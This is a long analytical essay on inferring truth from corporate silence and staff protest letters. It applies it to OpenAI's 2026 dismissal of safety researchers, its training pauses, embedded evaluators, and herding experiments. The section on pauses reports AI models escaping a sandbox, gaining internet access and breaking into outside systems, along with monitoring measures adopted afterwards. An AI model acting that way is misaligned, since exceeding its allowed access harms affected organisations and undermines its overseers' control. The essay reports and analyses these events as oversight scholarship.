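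OpenAI gave only a very general reason for firing the three researchers. The company said that day that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

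Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with posts of their own and an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of a press article about a new OpenAI model design that was supposedly harder to monitor. They said they had no motive to leak it, because the article had damaged their work on limiting such designs across the industry. Each also described a different reason for the dismissal.

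| Researcher | Reason the researcher reported hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the policies for the investigation were still being written |
| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |
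| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

The letter also mentions a rumour that the fired employees had shared a board-level memo. They said nobody at OpenAI had put this allegation to them, so they had no chance to answer it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak also said he was told the reason for his firing only verbally, without details of what he had said or when.

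OpenAI answered the next morning. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company was not more specific. It didn't publicly identify the information, the recipients or the rule each person had broken.

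The researchers also left things out of their letter. Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised another Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. In September its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of these chats used disappearing messages. The three had discussed their contacts with outsiders at some length in the letter but mentioned neither Greenblatt nor the phone checks.

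Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking. Someone passing on secrets would want to use them, but so would many people who work near security incidents and care about privacy. When the messages disappear, so does a record that might have cleared the sender.

OpenAI's public silence about details is probably only weak evidence too, because the company would have had reason to stay silent whether its case against the three was strong or weak. An employer that accuses named people of misconduct risks a defamation suit, and publishing the evidence might expose the information it wanted to protect.

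The company's silence towards the researchers is harder to excuse. Telling Korbak which message had broken which rule would have revealed little that he didn't already know. If his account is complete, the omission is modest evidence that the case against him was thin, though a lawyer expecting a lawsuit might advise saying as little as possible even if the case was strong. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with specifics, and predicted that it wouldn't. That would have been risky for someone who knew the company had proof, but less so for someone who expected its lawyers to prevent a reply.

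Either side could have sent a more convincing signal. The three could have publicly agreed to let OpenAI release its findings about them. OpenAI could have given the file to an independent investigator, as its new board did after Altman's dismissal.

The two accounts could also both be true. Staff may break an information rule because they think safety requires it, and a company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders could tell strict enforcement from a pretext only if they knew what happened to other employees who broke the same rule. In one earlier public case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A second disputed case of this kind is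 consistent with either strict enforcement or a pretext.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter dated 29 October from twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives. They asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, why it was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They asked for a reply by 13 November, but none appears to have been reported by early December.

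The colleagues who remain at OpenAI mostly don't know the reasons for the dismissals either, so they have to guess which conversations could get them fired. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, then whatever OpenAI's motive was, silence from its safety staff is now weaker evidence that all is well than it was in September.

### Two pauses with published reasons

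OpenAI was more forthcoming about its two training pauses. The first, in August, followed a model's escape from its sandbox. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company wrote that the second pause stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. It also described what it had changed before resuming. For example, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The second pause ended on the day news of the dismissals broke.

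The difference fits Verrecchia's model, because a company has less to lose by explaining a pause. It can describe an AI model's misconduct without defaming anyone. It may also have little choice but to explain. NPR reported that OpenAI was already notifying organisations whose systems its agents had affected, and any of them could have gone to the press.

A company's admission that its product misbehaved is more believable than its praise for the product, but OpenAI still chose which parts of the story to tell. Representative Greg Casar, who had asked for information about the Hugging Face break-in, called OpenAI's first response insufficient because it left out the incident logs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). In the October letter, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring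 its newest models during tests. They wrote that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned those warnings. Constantin reported that OpenAI did announce that its new monitors, when run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A successful replay is the kind of evidence a company would choose to publish, whereas the logs might have helped or hurt OpenAI.

Even basic facts remained unclear. On 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed. By the company's later account, the September pause had ended four weeks before their request.

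Published reasons still help outsiders judge a decision. Outsiders can ask whether a sandbox escape justifies a two-week pause, and check later whether the promised safeguards appeared. To judge the unexplained dismissals, they have to start from the character and motives of people they have never met.

### Showing the evidence to a third party

A company that can't publish its evidence can show it to a third party whom both sides trust, who then publishes a verdict. The company loses less this way than by publishing the evidence itself. In the earlier example, a loss of 20 points from disclosure kept every board with reasons below 40 silent. If showing the evidence privately loses only 5, the threshold falls to 10. The third party can also confirm that the evidence exists, so a company with weak evidence can no longer pass as one with none, as it can in Dye's model. A company that refuses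 even private inspection then looks worse than one that only refuses to publish.

Anthropic went furthest in giving outside evaluators access in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

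Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates its power and independence. An examiner has legal powers and works for the state, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle with it. METR has still published unwelcome findings, including that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much its AI research was accelerating. Redactions are a more visible limit, and METR's assessment of Anthropic that November was heavily redacted.

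OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The three researchers dismissed in October had feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR within weeks, which counts against the theory that it dismissed them to shut out outside evaluators. This doesn't count very heavily, because OpenAI would have had strong reasons to sign whatever its motive for the dismissals. Altman had publicly promised evaluators access in September, and members of Congress were demanding oversight.

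Outsiders can also draw inferences from the silence of evaluators inside a company. Suppose an evaluator publishes only when it finds a serious problem. It raises the alarm in 80% of cases where there is one and, by mistake, in 5% of cases where there isn't. Silence is then 4.75 times as likely if there is no serious problem (95% against 20%), so it is reassuring. If the company can delay half of all alarms until they no longer matter, the probabilities of silence become 97.5% and 60%, and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

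If an evaluator has promised regular reports and one doesn't appear on time, something has gone wrong, although it may be only a dispute over redactions or a shortage of staff. Outsiders can interpret a missing report much better if the evaluator's agreement with the company sets a publication date, limits how long the company may delay it, and lets the evaluator say that a delay or redaction has occurred. Without such terms, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator has found nothing or is waiting for permission to speak.

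An evaluator hired to test models has no duty to judge how the company treats its staff, and may know nothing about it. But METR had worked closely with Korbak and was better placed than almost any other outsider to say whether his contacts with it had been normal. NPR reported that METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI was then finalising its contracts with outside assessors, so METR had reason to avoid a public quarrel whichever side it believed.

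## How following others hides what people know

People who sign an open letter late can usually see who has already signed, and they may reasonably treat those names as evidence that the complaint is sound. But if they rely on the names, their own signatures no longer show anyone what they know.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates the problem with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Each of 100 diners starts out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each has an equally reliable private tip about which is better. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels out the second diner's own tip for B, which leaves only the initial 51%, so the second diner also chooses A. Every later diner does the same for the same reason,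 and all 100 eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

### The first three employees

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a similar model that is easier to apply to a protest. Suppose a board has made a contested decision that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Employees choose in turn whether to sign a protest, and each wants to sign only if the decision was unsound. Each has a private signal that is correct with probability *p*, and one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely. They can see whether earlier colleagues signed, but not those colleagues' signals.

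Ana goes first and has only her own signal. If she signs, everyone can tell that her signal pointed to an unsound decision. Ben goes next and signs if his signal agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and in this model he tosses a coin.

Cleo sees two signatures. Ana's signal certainly pointed to an unsound decision, and Ben's probably did. Together they outweigh Cleo's own signal even if it points to a sound decision, so she signs either way. This starts an information cascade. Dev, who is next, realises that Cleo would have signed anyway, so he learns nothing from her signature. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in.

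Two refusals at the start lead to a run of refusals in the same way. If Ana and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and Cleo has to rely on her own signal, as Ana did.

### How much a long run is worth

Suppose the decision really was unsound. Ana and Ben both sign if both their signals are correct, which has probability *p*², or if only Ana's is correct and Ben's coin comes up in favour of signing, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)/2. These add up to *p*(1 + *p*)/2. The two make different choices with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and then the next two employees go through the same steps. The chance that the staff eventually settle on the right answer is therefore *p*(1 + *p*)/2 divided by 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), or

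*p*(1 + *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

With *p* = 0.7, the first two employees start a correct run 59.5% of the time, start a wrong one 19.5% of the time, and split the other 21% of the time. The staff end up right about 75% of the time, only five percentage points more often than one employee deciding alone. If eleven employees voted in secret, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

On the same figures, an outsider learns little more from a unanimous run of signatures than from Ana's alone. Ana's signature is 2.33 times as likely if the decision was unsound as if it was sound, and two opening signatures are 59.5/19.5, or about 3.05, times as likely. Everyone afterwards signs in either case, so the likelihood ratio is still 3.05 after 700 signatures. An outsider who starts at even odds should put the probability that the decision was unsound at 70% after seeing Ana sign, and at only 75%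 after seeing the whole company sign. If ten people had signed independently, the ratio would be about 4,800.

| Accuracy of each signal (*p*) | Ratio of one signature | Ratio of a unanimous run of two or more | Chance that the staff settle on the right answer | Chance that a secret majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 53% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.71 | 63% | 75% |
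| 0.7 | 2.33 | 3.05 | 75% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 86% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 15.5 | 94% | over 99.9% |

These ratios depend on what people do when their evidence cancels out. Eyster and Rabin (2010) assume that people then follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin. Under that assumption, the first two signatures reveal two signals, and the ratio for a run of signatures rises to 5.44 at *p* = 0.7. If people in Ben's position always copy Ana, the ratio falls to 2.33. In all three versions, the ratio does not grow after the second signature.

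A few refusals on the list make little difference either. Eyster and Rabin point out that a rational diner who sees 98 out of 100 people choose a restaurant is no more convinced than one who sees four out of six, because in both cases diners began following earlier choices once one option was two ahead.

Cascades also start quickly. At *p* = 0.7, the chance that one has begun by the time four people have chosen is 96%. Even if the signals are barely informative, the chance that ten people choose without starting one is less than 0.1%.

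### The order of signing

If the best-informed person signs first, the result can be worse. Suppose Ana's signal is correct 71% of the time and everyone else's is correct 70% of the time. When Ben's signal conflicts with Ana's, he no longer has a tie to break, because hers is slightly more reliable. He copies her, and so does everyone else. The staff are then right only 71% of the time, compared with 75% when Ana knew no more than the others. A vague public statement made before anyone chooses can have the same effect if it is slightly more reliable than each person's private signal.

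Some institutions have tried to keep people from hiding what they know by following others. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts use similar orders today. Banerjee showed that a group may do better if its first few members cannot see one another's choices. The organisers of a staff letter could get the same benefit by hiding the names until a deadline, but organisers who want many signatures have a reason to put the most senior names at the top.

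A letter also shows who signed but not who read it and declined. The 2021 survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have adopted something, but have no idea how many considered it before them. A run of refusals cannot start, because nobody can see a refusal. In a large enough group, a run of adoptions is certain to start whether or not adopting is the right choice. A long list of names on a staff letter would therefore be no evidence that the complaint is justified. The result changes if people have some idea how many others considered the choice before them. If a letter has been circulating for two days in a company of 700 and has nine signatures, employees can infer that many of their colleagues turned it down.

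This section has so far treated the order of choices as luck, but employees can usually decide when to sign. Waiting lets them learn from others, and people with good information have the least to learn. In Zhang's model, which the survey describes, everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then all the others copy that person at once. Hundreds of signatures in a few hours may therefore contain no more information than the first one. But people might also sign quickly without copying anyone, if they all have strong evidence or face the same deadline.

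In a model by Chamley and Gale, the more people delay an investment, the worse it looks to everyone else, and investment can stop altogether. A protest could fail in the same way if every employee with doubts about the board waited for someone else to sign first and took the others' hesitation as evidence against signing.

### What breaks a cascade

However long a cascade gets, the evidence supporting it stays as weak as it was at the start. At *p* = 0.7, that evidence gives odds of 3.05:1 that the decision was unsound. If new public evidence favours the board and is as strong as one employee's private signal, the odds fall to 1.31:1. The next employee will then refuse to sign if their own signal favours the board and sign if it doesn't, so choices reveal information again. Weaker evidence would also be enough, as long as its likelihood ratio was above 1.31. A source that was right only 57%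 of the time would meet that standard.

Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) also estimated how much occasional disclosures improve the final result. When signals are correct 75% of the time and there is no public information, the thousandth person in line has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if an average of one piece of public evidence comes out per thousand people, and to 98% if ten do. Each piece is no more accurate than one person's signal. A board that expects its staff to protest therefore has a reason to release evidence in instalments even if no single item would convince anyone, provided that the items are independent and the board does not pick only the favourable ones.

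A village in New Mexico may be an example of people following others. Its 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers disliked the taste. The growers could correct their mistake because they ate the corn, but employees who sign a protest may never find out what the board knew.

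Someone with better information can also break a cascade. At *p* = 0.7, an employee whose evidence is right more than 75% of the time should follow it whatever the others have done. Suppose one such employee has talked at length with a director, and colleagues know that this employee's evidence is right 90% of the time. If this employee refuses to sign, the odds that the decision was unsound drop from 3.05:1 to about 0.34:1. At those odds, the next employee refuses even with a signal that favours signing, and later employees do the same.

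Colleagues may not know who is well informed, but they can treat a refusal as a sign that the person refusing is. The 2021 survey discusses Callander and Hörner's model of a town where locals know which restaurant is good and tourists have only a vague idea. A diner who ignores the choice of everyone before them is probably a local, so in some cases a tourist who sees only how many people chose each restaurant should follow the minority. This inference works because tourists in the model never go against the crowd for reasons of their own. The earlier calculation showed that even a few people in a company who refuse automatically make a lone refusal much weaker evidence.

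In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) considered groups whose members have private evidence of different strengths. If there is a limit to how convincing any one person's evidence can be, the group may settle permanently on the wrong choice. Without such a limit, someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to overturn any mistaken run, and the group ends up right.

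Eyster and Rabin work out an intermediate case. If someone occasionally gets evidence strong enough to make them 95% sure that a protest is mistaken, rational people who start at even odds can settle on a mistaken protest no more than about 5% of the time. This holds only in the long run, which may be longer than a company has. In an earlier version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen (1996) concluded that the average wait for a correct run was infinite unless some signals settled the question outright. Later work covered in the 2021 survey found that the wait can be finite, depending on how rare very strong signals are. In a five-day dispute, a few hundred employees might never hear from anyone with decisive evidence, especially if only the directors they are protesting against have it.

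Employees also have to make an effort to find things out. According to the 2021 survey, if getting information takes even a little effort, people can remain permanently mistaken in models where they would otherwise have learned the truth. An employee who sees 300 names on a letter has little reason to spend an afternoon trying to get an answer from a director.

Smith and Sørensen found that when people want different things, their choices can stay divided forever without anyone learning more from them. Suppose cautious employees sign a protest if they think the board's safety concerns were a pretext, while employees who want faster releases sign if they think the concerns were genuine. Each new signature could come from either group, so outsiders might learn nothing about the board's motive from the total.

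### Copying to protect a reputation

People in a cascade copy others because they think the others are probably right, but people may also copy others they think are wrong, to protect their own reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who care about how able they appear to future employers. Able managers tend to receive the same accurate information, while less able ones receive noise. A manager who agrees with a colleague therefore looks more able, and one who makes the same mistake as a colleague looks less foolish than one who is wrong alone. As a result, the second manager to choose may copy the first and ignore substantial private information.

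A safety researcher who privately thinks the board was right could still sign a protest, because if the protest turns out to be a mistake, hundreds of respected colleagues will have made it too. Outsiders cannot tell this signature from one that Cleo or Dev would give. An anonymous survey might reveal the difference, since Cleo and Dev would say that the decision was probably unsound and the researcher would say that it was sound. In the earlier model of a signature under pressure, people like this researcher belong to the share *m* who sign regardless of what they know.

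Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) note in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* that concern for reputation can also lead some managers to break away from the herd. In AI safety, some people have built careers on warning against the consensus, and they might lose more respect by signing a popular letter than by refusing. If so, their refusals are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Counting copies as independent evidence

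All these calculations assume that people know when others are copying. Eyster and Rabin studied what happens if they don't. In their model, people understand that each earlier choice reflects what that person believed, but forget that those beliefs came partly from watching others. If 100 people in a row go to the same restaurant, someone who reasons this way counts 100 signals in its favour, when a rational observer would count two.

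The mistake gives the earliest signals far too much weight. Suppose each person states exactly how likely they think a claim is. The second person's estimate already includes the first person's signal, so a naive third person who adds up the two estimates counts that signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times and the fifth eight times. Misleading early signals can therefore outweigh any amount of good evidence that comes later.

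In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive people became completely confident of the wrong answer about 11% of the time, while rational people in the same setting always learned the truth eventually. In other settings, rational people can settle on a wrong answer, but they are rarely confident about it. If they start from even odds, they can be 99% sure of something false at most about 1% of the time, whatever they have seen others do.

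Journalists and investors can make the same mistake. An outsider who treats ten signatures in a cascade as independent will calculate odds of about 4,800:1, when the right figure is about 3:1. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think it is unrealistic to expect people to fully discount copied choices.

Naive copying also makes a run of signatures harder to break, because the copiers become more certain with each new one. Evidence that would have changed their minds on the first day may have no effect by the fourth.

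### How well the model fits a company's staff

In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues list four conditions for applying the model to real cases. People must choose in sequence, combine private information with what they have seen others do, and learn more from others' actions than from conversation. Penalties and other effects of one person's choice on another must not push people towards the same choice.

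A staff letter usually meets the first condition well enough. The choices don't have to follow a strict order, and people don't need to see the whole history, because they could learn just as much from a running total of signatures and refusals.

The condition about private information is more doubtful, since most signers of the OpenAI letter of November 2023 did not know the directors' reasons. If a typical signer's evidence about those reasons was right 52% of the time, a unanimous run of signatures, however long, would be only 1.11 times as likely if the signers were right as if they were wrong. Employees of one company also get much of their information from the same meetings and message channels. If eleven people rely on the same misleading announcement, even a secret vote will not correct the error.

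Colleagues also talk to each other, which could help a great deal even if they share only some of their evidence. In *Social Learning with Questions*, Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian (2018) modelled people who may each ask only the previous person one yes-or-no question, and proved that with well-chosen questions the group still learns the truth in the long run. But everyone has to follow a plan for which questions to ask, and many people have to pass on information that is of no use to them. The researchers also assume that answers are truthful, reasoning that people who have already chosen gain nothing by lying. An employee who has just signed a protest, however, often does have something to gain by lying, because the protest is more likely to succeed if others join.

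Casual conversation may not help as much. In an example from the 2021 survey, each person learns the previous person's private signal, yet wrong cascades can still last forever. The model's predictions are probably most accurate when employees are afraid to discuss a decision and can only watch what others do.

Staff letters fail the last condition most clearly. A threat to resign is more effective, and less risky for each person, when many colleagues make it too. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in the 2021 survey that if people gain even slightly from acting alike, Ben copies Ana when his signal disagrees with hers, instead of tossing a coin. The whole run of choices then reveals only Ana's signal. If the gain is large enough, even Ana's choice may not reveal her signal, because she may sign in the hope that others will follow.

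Outsiders can sometimes work out why people acted alike from how they respond to new evidence. Unity based on penalties or shared interests tends to strengthen as more people join, while a rational cascade stays easy to break. If the board published good evidence for its decision and many employees then withdrew their signatures, those employees had probably been relying on one another's judgement. If almost nobody withdrew, the employees may have had other reasons to stay together, or they may have mistaken several hundred copied signatures for several hundred independent opinions.

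## What experiments and field studies of herding found

In the cascade model, once two colleagues agree, everyone after them ignores their own evidence. Economists have tested this in laboratories since the 1990s, because in a laboratory they can see both each person's private evidence and the choice that person then makes.

### The urn experiment

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first such test in 1997. An experimenter secretly picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse. Six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and guess aloud which urn it came from. A single draw indicated the correct urn two times in three, so a student who heard two guesses of A and then drew a *b* should still have guessed A.

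Students often followed the earlier guesses, but less often than the model predicts. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2004) reports that 64% of Anderson and Holt's sequences contained a run of matching guesses that lasted to the end, while the model predicts about 99%. Another 27% contained a run that somebody broke. Students went against a run more than 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it.

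These departures change what an outsider can learn from a long run. Suppose the two rates are exactly 25% and 5%. If a run is wrong, two thirds of newcomers draw a ball that contradicts it, and about 18% of all newcomers break it. If the run is right, about 12% do. A break is therefore 1.57 times as likely if the run is wrong, and each extra follower is 1.08 times as likely if it is right. Ten extra followers in a row are about 2.2 times as likely if the run is right, whereas in the pure model they add no information. The true figure is probably lower, because runs become harder to break the longer they last.

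Six people are too few to show what happens to a run over time. Goeree and colleagues put students at Caltech and UCLA in lines of 20 or 40 and varied how often the balls indicated the right answer. Only 25 of their 322 sequences contained a run that nobody broke. There was no such run in the 56 sequences with 40 people and balls that were right five times in nine. Runs formed, collapsed and formed again, on average between three and eight times per sequence.

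In 84% of cases, the person who broke a run had drawn a ball that contradicted it. That supports treating a lone refusal as a sign of contrary evidence, although that evidence can be wrong. The people who chose next also seemed to notice the break, since more than three quarters chose in line with their own ball.

Breaks helped the group correct its mistakes, but slowly. After a wrong run broke, the next run was on the right urn about 21% of the time. After a right run broke, the next was on the wrong urn less than 6% of the time. Most wrong runs formed again on the same urn, so a line needed many breaks before it was likely to end up on the right one.

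### Professional traders

*Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) tested whether students behave like people who weigh information for a living. In the study, 54 undergraduates and 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade played the urn game. The stakes were $4 per guess for the professionals and $1 for the students. When ignoring their own ball was the right choice under the model, 61% of the students and 49% of the professionals ignored it, a difference that could be due to chance.

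The professionals followed the model less closely overall but earned about as much relative to the stakes. Their groups made more mistakes early on, so early guesses were weaker evidence. Alevy and colleagues estimated that a professional who heard two guesses of A and drew a *b* should have put the probability of A at only 51%, compared with 67% if nobody made mistakes. Professionals who guessed according to their own ball therefore gave up almost nothing in expected earnings. The same reasoning could excuse an employee who holds out against colleagues known to sign things carelessly.

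In another version, the experimenters added four *a* balls to each urn, so that urn A held six *a* balls and one *b*, and urn B held five and two. Drawing an *a* now revealed very little about which urn was in use, and a single *b* was stronger evidence than three *a* draws. Both groups tended to count the balls drawn instead of considering how much each one revealed. When counting gave the right answer, 76% of decisions in each group were sound. When it gave the wrong answer, the share fell to 49% for students and 42% for professionals. Someone who simply counts signatures on a staff letter will likewise let three uninformed signers outweigh one colleague with first-hand knowledge.

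But unlike the students, the professionals were more willing to join a run if the people ahead of them had played well in earlier rounds. Of the runs that professionals joined in this version, 12% were wrong, compared with 25% for students. The professionals also improved with practice, and the rate at which they joined wrong runs fell from 13% in the first three rounds to 2% in the last three. They had the advantage, though, of learning the right answer after every round.

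### Do people follow too little?

Several early experiments suggested that people trust their own evidence too much. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than Bayes' rule.

The best-known evidence comes from *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), which pooled 13 experiments. For each situation participants faced, Weizsäcker used the results to work out how often a person's own signal was wrong, and therefore whether following others would have been the better choice. The average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above about 2:1, although anything above 1:1 should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, most participants failed to do it.

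In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a reply to Weizsäcker, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a flaw in this method. The experimenters had told participants how reliable their signals were, but Weizsäcker estimated reliability from the results. When a situation came up only a dozen times, chance could make a good signal look poor. In four treatments, the estimates implied that even the first person to choose could gain by going against their own signal, which is impossible. Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues also tried the method on simulated players who judged the odds correctly but made occasional errors, and it wrongly made them look too reluctant to follow others.

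They then repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95% of the data were the same as before. In this analysis, people went against their own signal once the odds that it was wrong reached about 1.6:1. They made the right choice in 60% of the situations where following others paid more, up from 44% in the original analysis. Participants' mistakes cost them fairly little, as they earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid in those situations and 93% in the others.

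The original finding holds in a weaker form. People still follow others a little less than they should, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues confirmed that people choose worse when earlier choices contradict their own signal, even when they have the same amount to gain. But the bias may not be a fixed trait, because the same researchers found almost none of it in a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, where participants had far more practice.

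This reluctance makes a run of signatures slightly better evidence. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and their colleagues, from the earlier staff protest example, go against their own signals only at odds above 1.56:1, the unrounded figure from the reply. If Ben's signal conflicts with Ana's choice, he now follows his signal instead of tossing a coin. When signals are weak, several people after him also follow their own signals, so each of their signatures adds information. The table assumes that everyone signs and that each person knows how the others decide.

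| Accuracy of each signal | Signatures that add information | Ratio of a unanimous run | Ratio if people toss a coin when evidence is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.38 | 1.71 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5.44 | 3.05 |

A list of 700 names is still weak evidence in every row. If the signers have hardly any relevant information, an outsider who starts at even odds would reach an estimate of 53% without the signers' reluctance to copy, and only 64% with it.

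### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also misjudge how much information a crowd has. This mistake is hard to detect in the urn game, because a student who hears four guesses of A and wrongly treats them as four independent draws will guess A, which is usually the best guess anyway.

In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) gave each participant a private whole number, which could be negative, and showed them all the entries that earlier participants had made. The task was to enter the sum of one's own number and the private numbers of everyone before, and people earned more the closer they came to the correct sum.

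When participants went one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the latest entry, which already included all the earlier numbers. They did so in 75% of cases. Most errors came from counting earlier numbers more than once. Participants still earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else's entries.

The results were much worse when participants went four at a time. Suppose the first four have numbers that add up to 5. Each member of the second group correctly adds 5 to their own number. If the second group's own numbers add up to −2, its four entries total 4 × 5 − 2 = 18. That total contains the first group's numbers four times. A member of the third group should count them only once, so they have to subtract 3 × 5 from 18, which leaves 3, and then add their own number. Someone who adds up every entry on the screen starts from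 23 instead of 3.

Only about 35% of people in the third group subtracted anything, and about 10% did in later groups. By the end, the entries in most games were ten times too far from zero. Participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone else and entering only their own number.

A staff letter can easily produce the same pattern. Organisers might publish an updated list every few hours, so each batch of signers would have seen the earlier ones. To judge the fourth list properly, a reader would have to work out how many people added their names because of the first list.

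Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, had participants estimate an unknown quantity from four messages sent by computers rather than people. In one task, four independent computers produced the signals 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because each of the last three messages was the average of the first computer's signal and one other. Participants knew this, and could recover the original 9 by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12.

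Many participants didn't correct for the shared source. The typical estimate was 9.1 in this group and 8 in the other, although both had the same information. Estimates leaned towards the shared source by a statistically significant amount in nine of the ten tasks. Most participants either corrected for the shared source almost fully or simply averaged the four messages.

When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, people spent longer on each task but made the same mistake. On a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction), the median in their appendix was 0.68 at normal stakes and 0.65 at triple stakes. People could do the arithmetic but hadn't noticed that they needed to. With only two computers and two messages, the median was 0. It rose to 0.25 when two computers fed a larger number of messages, even though the arithmetic was no harder. Most people also answered correctly when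 the experimenters drew attention to the difference by showing them both the shared-source and the independent version.

A reporter who hears the same story from five OpenAI employees is in a similar position, except that the reporter has no diagram showing who told whom. Asking each employee how they know the story would help the reporter more than finding a sixth employee to repeat it.

### How both errors can occur together

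A person who trusts their own evidence too much should resist the crowd, and a person who counts copied decisions as independent should give in to it too easily. The same person can make both errors, because the first affects how much weight they give their own evidence and the second affects how fast the weight they give other people's evidence grows as more people join the crowd.

Suppose signals are right 70% of the time, so each multiplies the odds by 2.33. Every employee counts their own signal twice and treats each earlier signature as an independent signal. An employee whose signal favours the board will then refuse to join one or two signers but will join three, though someone reasoning correctly might already have joined two. After ten signatures, the same employee puts the odds against the board at about 880:1, even after allowing for their own signal. The correct odds are about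 5:1, because only the first three signatures contained any information.

Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found a similar mixture in the laboratory. Participants gave too much weight to signals that overlapped moderately or strongly, and too little to signals that overlapped only slightly. They showed that people can make both mistakes if they neglect overlap and overestimate how precise the signals are.

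Eyster and colleagues cite an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer (2015) in which experts with very precise private information tended to do badly because they followed the crowd when enough less-informed players disagreed with them. If this also happens in companies, the few employees who know why a board acted may sign the protest against it. They would then not provide the refusal that, in the model, could break a cascade.

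### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In field studies, researchers can't see people's private signals, so they have to show that people acted alike because they watched each other and not simply because they faced the same facts.

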